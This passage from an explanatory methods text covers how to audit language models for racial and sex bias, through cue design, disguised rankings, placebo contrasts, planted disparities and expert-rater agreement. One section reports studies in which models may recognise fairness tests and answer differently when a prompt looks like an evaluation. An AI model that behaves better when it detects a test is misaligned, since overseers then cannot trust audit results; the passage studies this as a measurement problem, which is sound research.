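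For every request, the researchers calculated how far adding a cue shifted the answer. They then correlated the shifts from pairs of cues across requests. A correlation near 1 means that two cues shifted the same answers in the same direction. The table gives the average correlations for race.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Same group, different name lists | 0.99 |
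| Same group, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other types of cue | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, different types of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

The pattern of answers depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. A note saying the user was named Tyrone changed the answers in much the same way as a note with a White name, but a request in dialect changed them quite differently.

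These correlations don't show that the models treated the groups equally. A constant difference doesn't affect a correlation, so lowering the recommended salary by $1,000 for every Black user would leave the correlation between the groups unchanged. All the shifts are also measured against the same answers without a cue, and random error in those answers probably raises every correlation somewhat.

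Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for Black and White users across nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues for men and women also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine. A single cue gave the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for sex. Names rarely differed from the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations for race. The majority is not necessarily right, and three of the cues counted toward it were lists of names.

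Models recognise some cues much better than others. When researchers asked for the user's race, LLaMA and GPT-5.2 identified Black users from labels more than 99 percent of the time. From names, LLaMA identified them 5 to 11 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 9 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the list of names. From earlier conversations, no model reached 2 percent. An audit that finds no difference between names may therefore have used a cue that the model mostly failed to recognise.

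The other reason is that cues change the text. The type of cue accounted for 45 percent of the variation in the prompts' reading level. Dialect lowered the level and earlier conversations raised it, and reading level significantly predicted the answers for every model and type of advice. The clearest case is OLMo2, which never identified a user as Black from dialect but had the largest gaps between dialect and standard English of the three models. It seems to have responded to the form of the sentences without connecting them to race. For White users, that comparison used the original request in standard English, because a White regional dialect would have brought in region and class.

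Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that occur in real use and reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, instead of one pooled figure. They also advise checking beforehand how well the model recognises each cue and what else the cue changes. Their models wrote no free text, so the study can't show how much expert scores would vary between cues. There is little reason to expect less variation, because a model can respond to a cue in many more ways in a care plan than in a yes-or-no answer.

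### Why one name per group is not enough

If every Black patient in an audit is called Lakisha and every White patient Emily, no analysis can separate the effect of race from the effect of the name. The letters for Lakisha may score lower because the name signals that she is Black, or because of something peculiar to that name, such as a well-known person who has it. Generating more letters would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between Lakisha and Emily.

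In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) show how much individual names can matter. They asked seven models to choose among five invented family doctors whose names, ratings, fees and other details varied independently. They used four first names and four surnames for each of ten combinations of sex and ethnicity. The models chose women 2.5 percentage points more often than men, and doctors with Black, Hispanic and South Asian names 1.3 to 2.9 points more often than those with White names.

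Before collecting the data, Gillani and Baig planned a placebo contrast between names within the same demographic combination. Changing the name should have made no difference, but it made a large one, with a test statistic of 370 compared with an expected average of about 30 if the names were interchangeable. They therefore treat their demographic estimates as signs of a tendency, confounded with the familiarity of particular names, rather than as precise values for each group.

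A simple model shows what more names achieve. Suppose that an expert score is the sum of an overall average, a group effect, an effect of the particular name and the random variation between letters. With *m* names and *n* letters in each group, the variance of the measured gap is

2σ²(name) / *m* + 2σ²(letter) / *n*

where σ(name) and σ(letter) are the standard deviations of the name effects and of the letters. Say these are 0.2 and 0.5 points, and the researcher collects 50 letters per group. With one name per group, the standard error of the gap is 0.30 points. With ten names and five letters for each, it falls to 0.13, although the number of letters is the same. An analysis that ignores names would report 0.10 both times. A gap of 0.3 points between Emily and Lakisha would then look like strong evidence when it is no larger than its true standard error.

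A regression with a random effect for name treats the names as a sample from a larger pool, estimates how much scores vary from one name to the next, and widens the confidence interval accordingly. The result then applies to names of that kind, not just the ones tested. With only four or five names per group, the regression can estimate the variation only roughly. The same applies to other cues, so an audit that uses earlier conversations needs many of them for each group.

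Averaging over names removes the quirks of individual names, but not the effects of what the names in a group have in common. The three lists in the study by Tonneau and colleagues shared few names but gave nearly identical results, which suggests that 50 names for each combination of race and sex were enough. But every name on them was strongly associated with a single race, and if such names also suggest a lower class, adding more of them would not remove that signal.

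### Profiles that combine several attributes

One remedy for the class signal in names is to vary class separately. The researcher gives both Black and White names to low-income and high-income patients, then compares the names within each income level. The nursing audit applied the same idea to five attributes. In a fully crossed design, every income level appears equally often with every education level, so the analysis can separate their effects even though income and education are correlated in real life.

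Crossing age with education and income can produce very unusual people, such as a 20-year-old with a master's degree and a high salary. Dafoe and colleagues call this limit the plausibility constraint. The more details a scenario fixes, the more likely it is to describe something readers can't believe, such as a Western European democracy under Sharia law. Readers may then invent an explanation, like family money, and the versions are no longer equivalent. A model could do something similar, or produce odd text because it has learned little about such people.

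Rare profiles also distort the average. A fully crossed audit gives each profile the same weight, however few patients match it. If a model writes worse plans only for highly educated people with very low incomes, the overall gap will overstate how often a hospital's patients get worse plans. The researcher can correct this by weighting each profile by its share of the hospital's patients. The researcher can also leave out the impossible combinations, but this brings back some of the correlation between attributes that crossing had removed, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate.

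Repeating the analysis without the least plausible profiles can also help. When Gillani and Baig did this with their doctor profiles, their main estimates moved by at most a few percentage points and kept the same direction. A change that small matters little to the 31-point effect of a better patient rating, but it could matter to the effects of names, which were only one to three points.

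## How the case and the question are put

The auditor decides how much to write about the patient, whether to show the model one version or several together, and whether to ask for a number, a ranking or a letter. Each choice can change the result. Nghiem and colleagues found in 2024 that the same two models favored women when choosing among job candidates, but recommended lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when shown candidates one at a time. The task and the number of candidates shown both differed, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

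### Rating, ranking and dividing money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) varied how the case and the question were put, each separately. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and gave them names signalling four racial groups and two sexes. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

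The direction of the bias depended on the task. When models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, Black claimants did no better or worse than White claimants, and Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower. Both effects are small, and the ranking gap amounts to dropping one place in about one ranking out of fifteen.

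Asking models to divide money gave a third result, which depended on how obvious the comparison was. In what Lukk calls transparent bundles, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised bundles, each name came with a different story, and equal splits by race fell to 2 percent. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be chance, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation raises the average instead of cancelling out.

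Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. The models may detect an audit and behave well, they may respond to prompts that resemble bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical appeals equally.

### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They took 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, and combined each with the 40 names Lukk had used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received 40,726 requests in all. The models rated single cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked cases in groups of four.

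Before collecting data, the researchers planned one main test of whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. They found that it didn't. They also planned 36 comparisons (four group contrasts in three domains and three formats), and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

In the ratings, Black job applicants still scored higher than White applicants, as they did in Lukk's results, but the gap of 0.047 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092) was about half of Lukk's. The gap in lending was almost the same, at 0.045 points, and in triage it was close to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that a reader could take these results as a small, consistent advantage. In a further run with two models, letting them reason before answering reduced the hiring gap from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

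Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's own appeals through the five models. Both of Lukk's effects reappeared in the same direction, but their intervals included zero. Something about the aid appeals may therefore produce the reversal. The instructions may instead be responsible, because Lukk asked for a strict order while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

### How to disguise a comparison

A disguised ranking has to hide the comparison from the model while keeping it recoverable for the researcher. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in four steps:

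1. They chose four applications of different quality.
2. They gave each one a name from a different racial group.
3. They asked the model to rank the four.
4. They repeated the request with the names and applications rearranged, until every group had appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list.

The arrangement is called a Graeco-Latin square. The one below follows Lukk's layout, with the letters A to D standing for four different applications.

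| Request | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Suppose application A is the strongest and D the weakest, and a model ranks them on quality alone. Each group then gets each of the four ranks once, for an average rank of 2.5. If the model also favours whoever is listed first, each group benefits once. Any difference between the groups' averages must therefore come from the names or from chance, even though no single request shows two people with the same qualifications.

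The researchers built a placebo contrast in the same way, dividing four names associated with the same race and sex into arbitrary groups. Any gap between these groups arises without a demographic difference. Lukk's study had no such groups, so it is hard to know how much of its $121 gap would have appeared without a demographic difference.

### Why ties reveal no preference

When the four applications were identical apart from names of different races, the models ranked them equal every time. This does not necessarily show fairness, because the models also ranked the applications equal every time when Vohra and Ravikiran took all four names from the same group and varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models never ranked the applications equal in the disguised and placebo bundles, where the applications differed in quality.

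The instructions allowed equal ranks, and a model reading the same application four times has no reason to rank one copy above another. It might tie them even if it would favour one group in a closer contest between different people. The ties therefore cannot be used to estimate bias, and all of the study's ranking results come from the disguised bundles.

This also weakens Lukk's argument that equal splitting is specific to race and sex. Lukk based it on the finding that the models rarely split the money equally when appeals differed in the cause of the need. But a donor might care whether someone lost a job through layoffs or through drinking. A hobby is a better comparison because, like race and sex, it shouldn't matter, and in the later study differences in hobby produced just as many ties. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this doesn't settle how Lukk's models would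 have divided money between people with different hobbies.

Forbidding ties causes a different problem, because a model forced to choose between demographic groups may appear to prefer one when neither has any meaningful connection to the case (*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, 2026). Some of Lukk's models gave tied ranks anyway, in 6.8 percent of the transparent race bundles. Lukk's main analysis excluded these answers as malformed, but including them barely changed the results.

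### Whether the model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of five possible purposes, including a test of fairness or demographic bias, and once without a list. The table shows how often the models called the request a fairness or bias test.

| What the request contained | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
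|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised comparison of races | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo, no demographic comparison | 74% | 5% |
| One application alone | 10–96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list led the models to answer that they were seeing fairness tests. They identified 74 percent of the placebo bundles as fairness tests although those bundles compared no groups, so the 70 percent for disguised comparisons isn't evidence that the models recognised them. The open answers suggest that they almost never did. That evidence is limited too, because a keyword rule scored the open answers and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

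The open question also produced false positives, since the models called the comparison of hobbies a bias test as often as the comparison of races. They seem to recognize an audit by its identical applications. But bundles of identical applications always produced both ties and recognition, so the study can't show whether recognition caused the ties.

Other experiments changed how much a prompt looked like a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied which pronouns six models used for a person with a given physical attribute, such as long hair. Adding instructions or mentioning gender made the models use "they" more often and "he" less often. When the researchers made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published bias tests, the scores shifted significantly and sometimes reversed.

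*Value Leakage* (2026) found that explicitly telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all of them. That bias came from the models' own values and was unrelated to demographic groups.

A model could respond differently to prompts that resemble bias tests without understanding that someone is testing it. Gao and Kreiss point out that training data contains many bias tests, and that a model could have learned which answers tend to follow such text. Either way, its behaviour on these prompts may not carry over to ordinary use.

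### Planted disparities and what the null result excludes

Finding no difference means little if the audit couldn't have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their audit by adding disparities of known size to the triage rankings and running the usual analysis.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
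| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the size of the planted disparity, but the analysis could distinguish only the two larger disparities from zero. Lukk's effects were closer in size to the smaller ones. Planting a disparity in the rankings also tests only the later stages of the audit. It can't show whether the models picked up the race signalled by the names, and the researchers did not measure this.

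They therefore also used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a limit fixed in advance. They set the limits at Lukk's largest effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The rating results rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three domains, though only narrowly in hiring, where the gap could be up to 0.084 points.

The first hiring rankings were too imprecise to rule out Lukk's penalty. After seeing that result, the researchers added 600 disguised bundles, which limited the possible gap to at most 0.052 positions. They added none in lending or triage, where the rankings could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, two to three and a half times Lukk's figure. A penalty the size of Lukk's could therefore exist in either domain.

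The 0.052 limit in the hiring result comes from comparing Black and White applicants. It therefore doesn't directly exclude a penalty for Asian job applicants similar to Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian claimants.

### Position and wording

Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings, although the data can't establish that the position effect is larger. Gillani and Baig found a similar pattern when models recommended doctors. Being listed first was worth as much to a doctor as charging $11 less per visit, and the advantages linked to names were worth $7 to $14. If an auditor always lists the woman before the man, the position effect will look like a preference for women.

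The layout of the answer can also matter. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models two sets of multiple-choice fairness questions. They presented the options in 11 ways, such as with letters, numbers or bullets, and had the model give its answer either before or after its reasons. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times. On the four scores they examined, these choices typically accounted for 55 to 90 percent of the variation in a model's results. Some scores changed sign with the layout, so the same model appeared biased in opposite directions.

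Only the layout and chance varied within each analysis, and chance alone would produce a figure of about 19 percent. A high percentage therefore means that layout mattered more than chance, but not that it mattered more than the demographic group.

Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of the rating and ranking requests in their hiring study and found no detectable effect on the racial gap. In Lukk's study, models gave more money to people whose need had an outside cause than to those who had brought it on themselves. On a subset of appeals, the typical gap grew from $165 to $381 when the instructions told the models to consider who was most deserving. That instruction was a larger change than a paraphrase because it added a criterion. If one demographic group's vignettes invite more blame than another's, asking who deserves help could widen the gap between the groups.

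### An error in the study's own data

In the wording experiment, Black applicants scored 0.32 points lower than White applicants under one paraphrase because the two groups had received different applications, not because of the paraphrase. The gap was about seven times the size of the main rating gap and in the opposite direction.

To save requests, the researchers had used only some combinations of names and applications, and assigned them by a fixed schedule. Such schedules can have flaws that no one notices. Suppose a researcher pairs 12 applications with 8 names by going through both lists in order, restarting each list when it runs out. Application 1 is then paired alternately with names 1 and 5, and never with the other six. If names 1 and 5 are both Black, no White applicant has that application.

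Here too, the applications that appeared with Black names had averaged 2.96 points under the original instructions, and those with White names 3.39. In the main experiment, where every name had appeared with every application, both averages were 3.18. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the paraphrase shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. They then repeated the experiment with an equal share of each group's names for every application, and the effect was 0.01.

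The same error can occur in audits where experts score only a sample of the output. If a hospital tests ten vignettes and draws 50 letters at random for each sex, the women's sample may contain more of the difficult cases. The hospital can prevent this by drawing equal numbers of men's and women's letters from each vignette. The nursing audit did not have this problem because it used only one vignette.

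### Sparse and realistic cases

The amount of detail in a vignette can change the size of a bias. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, asked six models to advise on school pupils by answering on four-point scales. Some vignettes gave only a label such as "low-income", while others included grades and attendance. With the label alone, low-income pupils scored 0.59 points below an unlabelled pupil on questions about life after graduation, and affluent pupils scored 0.39 above. Across all groups, the average difference was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. The researchers suggest that models fill gaps in the information with demographic associations.

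Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that detail had the opposite effect. They asked models whether to interview job candidates and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps remained when the researchers removed diversity language from one company's description.

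These results are compatible because the added details were about different things. Adding a pupil's grades leaves less to guess about the pupil, but describing a company's culture gives no information about the candidate. The stricter standard may also have moved more candidates close to the cut-off. A yes-or-no answer reveals a slight preference only when the decision is close, since a strong candidate gets an interview under any name. If the standard is too strict, the gap disappears again. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older version of Claude for some of these tests because the newer one rejected almost everybody.

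An auditor needs to know whether a quick artificial test can stand in for the real task. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared artificial tests with realistic tasks as measures of stereotypes about gender and occupation. In one artificial test, models had to say whom a pronoun referred to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English.

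The researchers applied the same three measures of bias to both kinds of task. Among three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle one always scored as least biased on the artificial tests. On the realistic tasks, it was least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so bias in bedtime stories was a poor guide to bias in language exercises. These comparisons were small and used models from 2023, but they give no reason to trust a short test as a substitute for testing the letters or care plans a hospital will use.

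### What this means for audits of free text

Audits of free text avoid some of these problems. They usually send one vignette at a time, which rules out ties and any advantage from being listed first. When models described requests in their own words, they also never called single applications fairness tests. But those applications signalled race and sex only through a name, and a vignette with explicit labels may look more like a test. An auditor can check by asking the model in a separate session what the request was for, without giving it a list of answers.

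Free text has its own weakness, because models repeat what they read. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models read male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The versions differed in names and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Their salary estimates were 1 to 3 percent higher for the men on average, and their recommendations described the women as warmer and less assertive.

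The researchers then used the same descriptions for both sexes in 300 résumés. Names and pronouns alone rarely made a significant difference to the language of the recommendations, although some models still gave men higher salaries. Without this check, the recommendations would have looked like strong evidence of stereotyping, even though most of the difference came from words the researchers had put in the résumés. A vignette that describes the woman with the broken wrist as anxious and the man as impatient would cause the same problem in a discharge letter.

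The text can also hide a difference in the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude changed its answer when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of its written reasons mentioned either. Gillani and Baig likewise found that the models' stated reasons for recommending a doctor never referred to the doctor's demographic group or place on the list. An expert who reads one letter at a time could therefore find both letters well argued and score them highly, even though only one patient was offered a scan. Conversely, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a clinical model may give the same answer for two patients while adding assumptions about one patient's lifestyle or pain tolerance. An audit should record the decision in each letter as well as score the letter's quality.

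Results from short answers may not carry over to prose, because asking for reasons can change the decision. When Karvonen and Marks gave three models a company description and asked for only a yes or no, Black candidates had an advantage of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates. Asking for reasons also makes the prompt longer, so Morla and colleagues included a control instruction of similar length that did not ask for reasons.

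Placebo contrasts and planted disparities both work with expert scores. For a placebo, the researcher can request two sets of letters for the same woman, changing only a hobby, and have the physicians score them along with the rest. To plant a disparity, the researcher can take copies of the women's letters and delete the warning about numb fingers from one in five. If the physicians take off one point for each omission, the average should fall by 0.2 points. With 20 letters per group and scores that vary by about half a point, the standard error of the gap is 0.16, so the audit would usually miss a disparity of that size. Finding this out before the main scoring begins leaves time to ask the physicians to read more letters.

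## What expert scores measure

In the example of the broken wrist, two physicians score each discharge letter for completeness from 1 to 5. Completeness could mean that the letter covers everything in the hospital's guidelines, or everything this patient needs to know at home. If the physicians use different meanings, they will disagree even about letters they have both read carefully.

### From a text to a number

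A rubric settles such questions in advance. Its scale is anchored if each score has a description. A 5 for completeness might require advice on the cast, pain relief, exercises and warning signs, while a letter that omits the warning about numb fingers could score no higher than 2.

*Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)* (Abudari, Abu-abbas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a 34-item rubric for care plans written by AI. Experts score each item, such as whether the plan sets measurable goals with deadlines, from 1 (very poor or absent) to 4 (excellent). The 23 nursing experts practised on a sample plan, then worked alone, with the items in random order and without knowing which model had written each plan.

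Raters have to rely more on their own judgment when the rubric is looser. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six diabetes specialists to score answers to patients' questions about their glucose readings. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 wrote half the answers and the specialists wrote the other half, though nobody scored their own. The rubric defined six qualities, including clinical accuracy and empathy, but its scale simply ran from "very poor" to "excellent". During the scoring, the researchers had to explain how to judge "actionability" when a question did not call for any action.

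Many studies end with adjudication, in which the raters or another expert resolve disagreements. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of health misinformation, three doctoral students practised on ten answers, separately rated 100 more, and then discussed the worst disagreements with a specialist. Researchers should calculate agreement from the scores raters gave before such a discussion, because the discussion is meant to bring their scores together.

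### Two measures of agreement

Suppose the two physicians score five letters like this:

| | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 | Letter 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Second physician | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |

They agree exactly on only two letters, but they never differ by more than a point. Weighted kappa, the measure used for the nurses' scores, is calculated like this:

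κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement is commonly measured by squaring each difference. The squared differences here are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.6. To find the chance level, we pair each of the first physician's scores with each of the second's, which gives 25 pairs with an average squared difference of 2.6. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/2.6, or 0.77. Unweighted kappa, which treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference, would be 0.21 for the same scores.

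The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the letters:

ICC = V(letters) / [V(letters) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V(residual) covers the remaining disagreement. In the example the three variances are 1.25, 0.15 and 0.15, so the ICC is 0.81. This version measures absolute agreement. A second version, which measures consistency, leaves out V(raters) and gives 0.89. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) explains that a consistency ICC higher than the absolute one points to a systematic difference between raters. Here the second physician is stricter by 0.6 points. This doesn't bias the comparison between the sexes if both physicians score every letter, but if one scored the women's letters and the other the men's, the difference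 in strictness would look like a gap between the sexes.

Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of each rater's errors, so the average has a higher ICC than a single rater's scores. Studies often report only the higher figure. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) describes its expert scoring as highly reliable, with ICCs of 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five raters. The standard conversion gives an ICC of about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single rater.

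The specialists in the diabetes study were senior doctors with at least ten years' experience, yet they agreed least about whether an answer was clinically accurate. The ICC for a single specialist was 0.087 for clinical accuracy and reached its highest value, 0.324, for actionability and empathy. Averaging three specialists' scores raised these figures to 0.223 and 0.590.

The ICC also depends on how much the texts differ. If the five letters had been more alike, so that V(letters) was 0.1 instead of 1.25, the same two physicians with the same scoring habits would have had an ICC of only 0.25. This probably explains why, in the diabetes study, a single specialist's ICC for the overall score was 0.272 across all the answers, but 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among those written by specialists. The chatbot's answers scored 0.78 points higher on average, and much of the agreement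 may have been about that difference. All the letters in a matched-profile audit come from the same model, so raters may agree less about them than raters in a study that mixed good and bad sources.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

If the two physicians share a prejudice, they might score ten equally good letters, five for women and five for men, by giving every man's letter a 4 and every woman's letter a 3. Their kappa and ICC would both be 1, the highest possible value, even though the whole one-point gap comes from the physicians. V(letters) includes anything that makes the raters score some letters consistently higher than others, even if it is unrelated to quality.

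Low agreement between raters may mean that they were careless, or that they have different but defensible views of good care. Errors that don't depend on the patient's group make a gap between groups harder to detect, but don't favour any group. Having the raters score letters with planted faults can show whether their scores are accurate.

### Three groups of raters assess one model

*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a result can depend on who rates the outputs. The team, mostly at Google, assessed Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from 2023. The model's rate of bias is now mainly of historical interest, but the problems the team had measuring it still arise.

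They assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. One asks how to "detect breast cancer in gay men". The nurses in the care plan audit scored quality and left the researchers to compare groups, but these raters had to say directly whether an answer was biased. They used three rubrics:

- The independent rubric asks whether one answer contains bias.
- The pairwise rubric asks which of two answers to the same question is more biased.
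- The counterfactual rubric shows answers to two questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race or location. It asks whether the ideal answers would differ, how the actual answers differ, and whether the pair shows bias.

All three list six forms of bias, including stereotyped language, information that is wrong for some groups, and failure to challenge a prejudiced question. Eleven physicians, nine experts in health equity (the study and reduction of unfair differences in health) and 262 members of the American public gave 17,099 ratings in total. Five of the nine health equity experts also had medical training.

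The table gives the share of ratings that reported bias. The public rated only the mixed set, which combined 140 ordinary medical questions with 100 adversarial ones.

| What they rated | Physicians | Health equity experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the mixed set | 7.8% | 22.0% | 43% |
| Answers to EquityMedQA questions | 14.1% | 12.6% | – |
| Hand-written counterfactual pairs | 12.7% | 18.3% | – |

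The equity experts reported bias almost three times as often as the physicians on the mixed set, but at a similar rate on EquityMedQA, so greater sensitivity to bias does not fully explain the difference. The equity experts' own rates are also hard to reconcile. They reported bias in 22 percent of answers in the mixed set, but in only 3.0 percent of answers to a larger set of ordinary questions. If they flagged answers to the ordinary questions in the mixed set at that lower rate, they must have flagged nearly half the answers to its adversarial questions. Those questions may have been unusually provocative, or the result may depend on which experts rated which answers.

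The measured rate of bias also depends on how researchers combine the ratings. When an answer counted as biased only if most of its raters said so, the rates on the mixed set fell to 2 percent for physicians, 8 percent for equity experts and 21 percent for the public.

Among the public, raters aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68 percent of their ratings, compared with 22 percent for those over 65. Black raters reported it more often than White raters (59 versus 37 percent), while men and women did not differ significantly. Pfohl and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so the study can't show whether younger raters noticed real bias that older raters missed or were quicker to call a poor answer biased.

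How reliable these ratings appear depends on the statistic. For whether an answer on the mixed set was biased, Randolph's kappa was 0.74 for physicians and 0.40 for equity experts, while Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the same ratings, was 0.09 and 0.12. The statistics differ in how they correct for chance. For a yes-or-no question, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one half, whereas alpha bases it on how often the raters actually said yes. Two physicians agreed about 87 percent of the time, well above half. But physicians who flagged 7.8 percent of answers at random would have agreed about 86 percent of the time, because both would nearly always have said no. The physicians' agreement therefore came mostly from rating bias as rare, and they hardly agreed on which answers were biased.

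Agreement was no better with the counterfactual rubric, which is the closest of the three to a matched-profile audit. Alpha for the presence of bias was −0.11 for physicians and 0.11 for equity experts, where a value below zero means less agreement than chance. Alpha for whether the ideal answers should differ was 0.28 for physicians and −0.07 for equity experts. As expected, when raters thought the ideal answers should be the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed in content. There was no clear relationship when they thought the ideal answers should differ.

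Expert raters can agree and still be wrong. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Five physicians and five equity experts rated the answer, but only one in each group reported bias, so a majority vote would have found no bias. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that fatigue or the number of ideas in the rubric may have made the raters less sensitive.

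Some researchers have since used language models to do the scoring. *Toward Revealing Nuanced Biases in Medical LLMs* (2025), for example, uses them to score how severe the bias in a medical answer is. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 health studies that used models as raters and reports a median of only two human evaluators per study.

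### Scores near the top of the scale

In the diabetes study, half of the chatbot's overall scores were 4.5 or higher out of 5. The nurses' scores for GPT-4's care plans were similarly high. When most letters already earn a 5, a rater cannot give a better one a higher score. If men's and women's letters would all earn a 5 anyway and a model adds useful advice only to the men's, both groups of letters will still score 5 and the audit will find no gap.

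A short trial before the main scoring would reveal this problem, and the researcher could then make the top score harder to earn. Reducing the number of points on the scale can improve agreement, but it can also erase differences of a few tenths of a point, which an audit may be looking for. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to clinical questions, merged a five-point scale into three points because the intermediate options added variation without adding value.

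Asking raters which of two letters is better avoids the problem of letters clustering at the top of a rating scale, but raters may still see no difference. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, physicians compared the model's answers to ordinary questions with an older model's and judged the two equally biased or unbiased about 96 percent of the time. Equity experts did so about 79 percent of the time.

### One impression colouring every score

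A rater who likes a letter may score it highly on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. A warm, well-organised letter might then earn a high mark for safety despite a wrong dose. If so, an audit that reports separate gaps in completeness, clarity and safety would be counting one difference in raters' overall impressions three times.

Halo effects are hard to detect. In four of the five parts of the nursing rubric by Abudari and colleagues, the item scores rose and fell together closely enough for a single underlying factor to describe them. The researchers take this as evidence that each part measures one coherent quality, such as the quality of planning, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern.

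Their reported agreement between raters is 0.85 to 0.94, but in every part of the rubric it equals Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items agree with one another. The increase from the single-rater figures (0.49 to 0.75) to the averaged ones is also what averaging over the number of items in each part would produce. The calculation seems to have treated items as raters. If so, the figures show that an expert who scored one item highly tended to score the others highly, but not whether two experts agreed.

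The researcher can test for a halo effect by planting a fault that should affect only one quality. If deleting a safety warning also lowers the scores for clarity, the physicians are probably not judging safety and clarity separately. Having different physicians score different qualities would also help, but it requires more physicians.

The nurses' scores for GPT-4's care plans were almost unrelated across the three qualities, so a strong halo effect is unlikely there. A similar problem can affect ratings of bias, because raters may call a poor answer biased even when it isn't. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the disagreement between their groups.

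### Length

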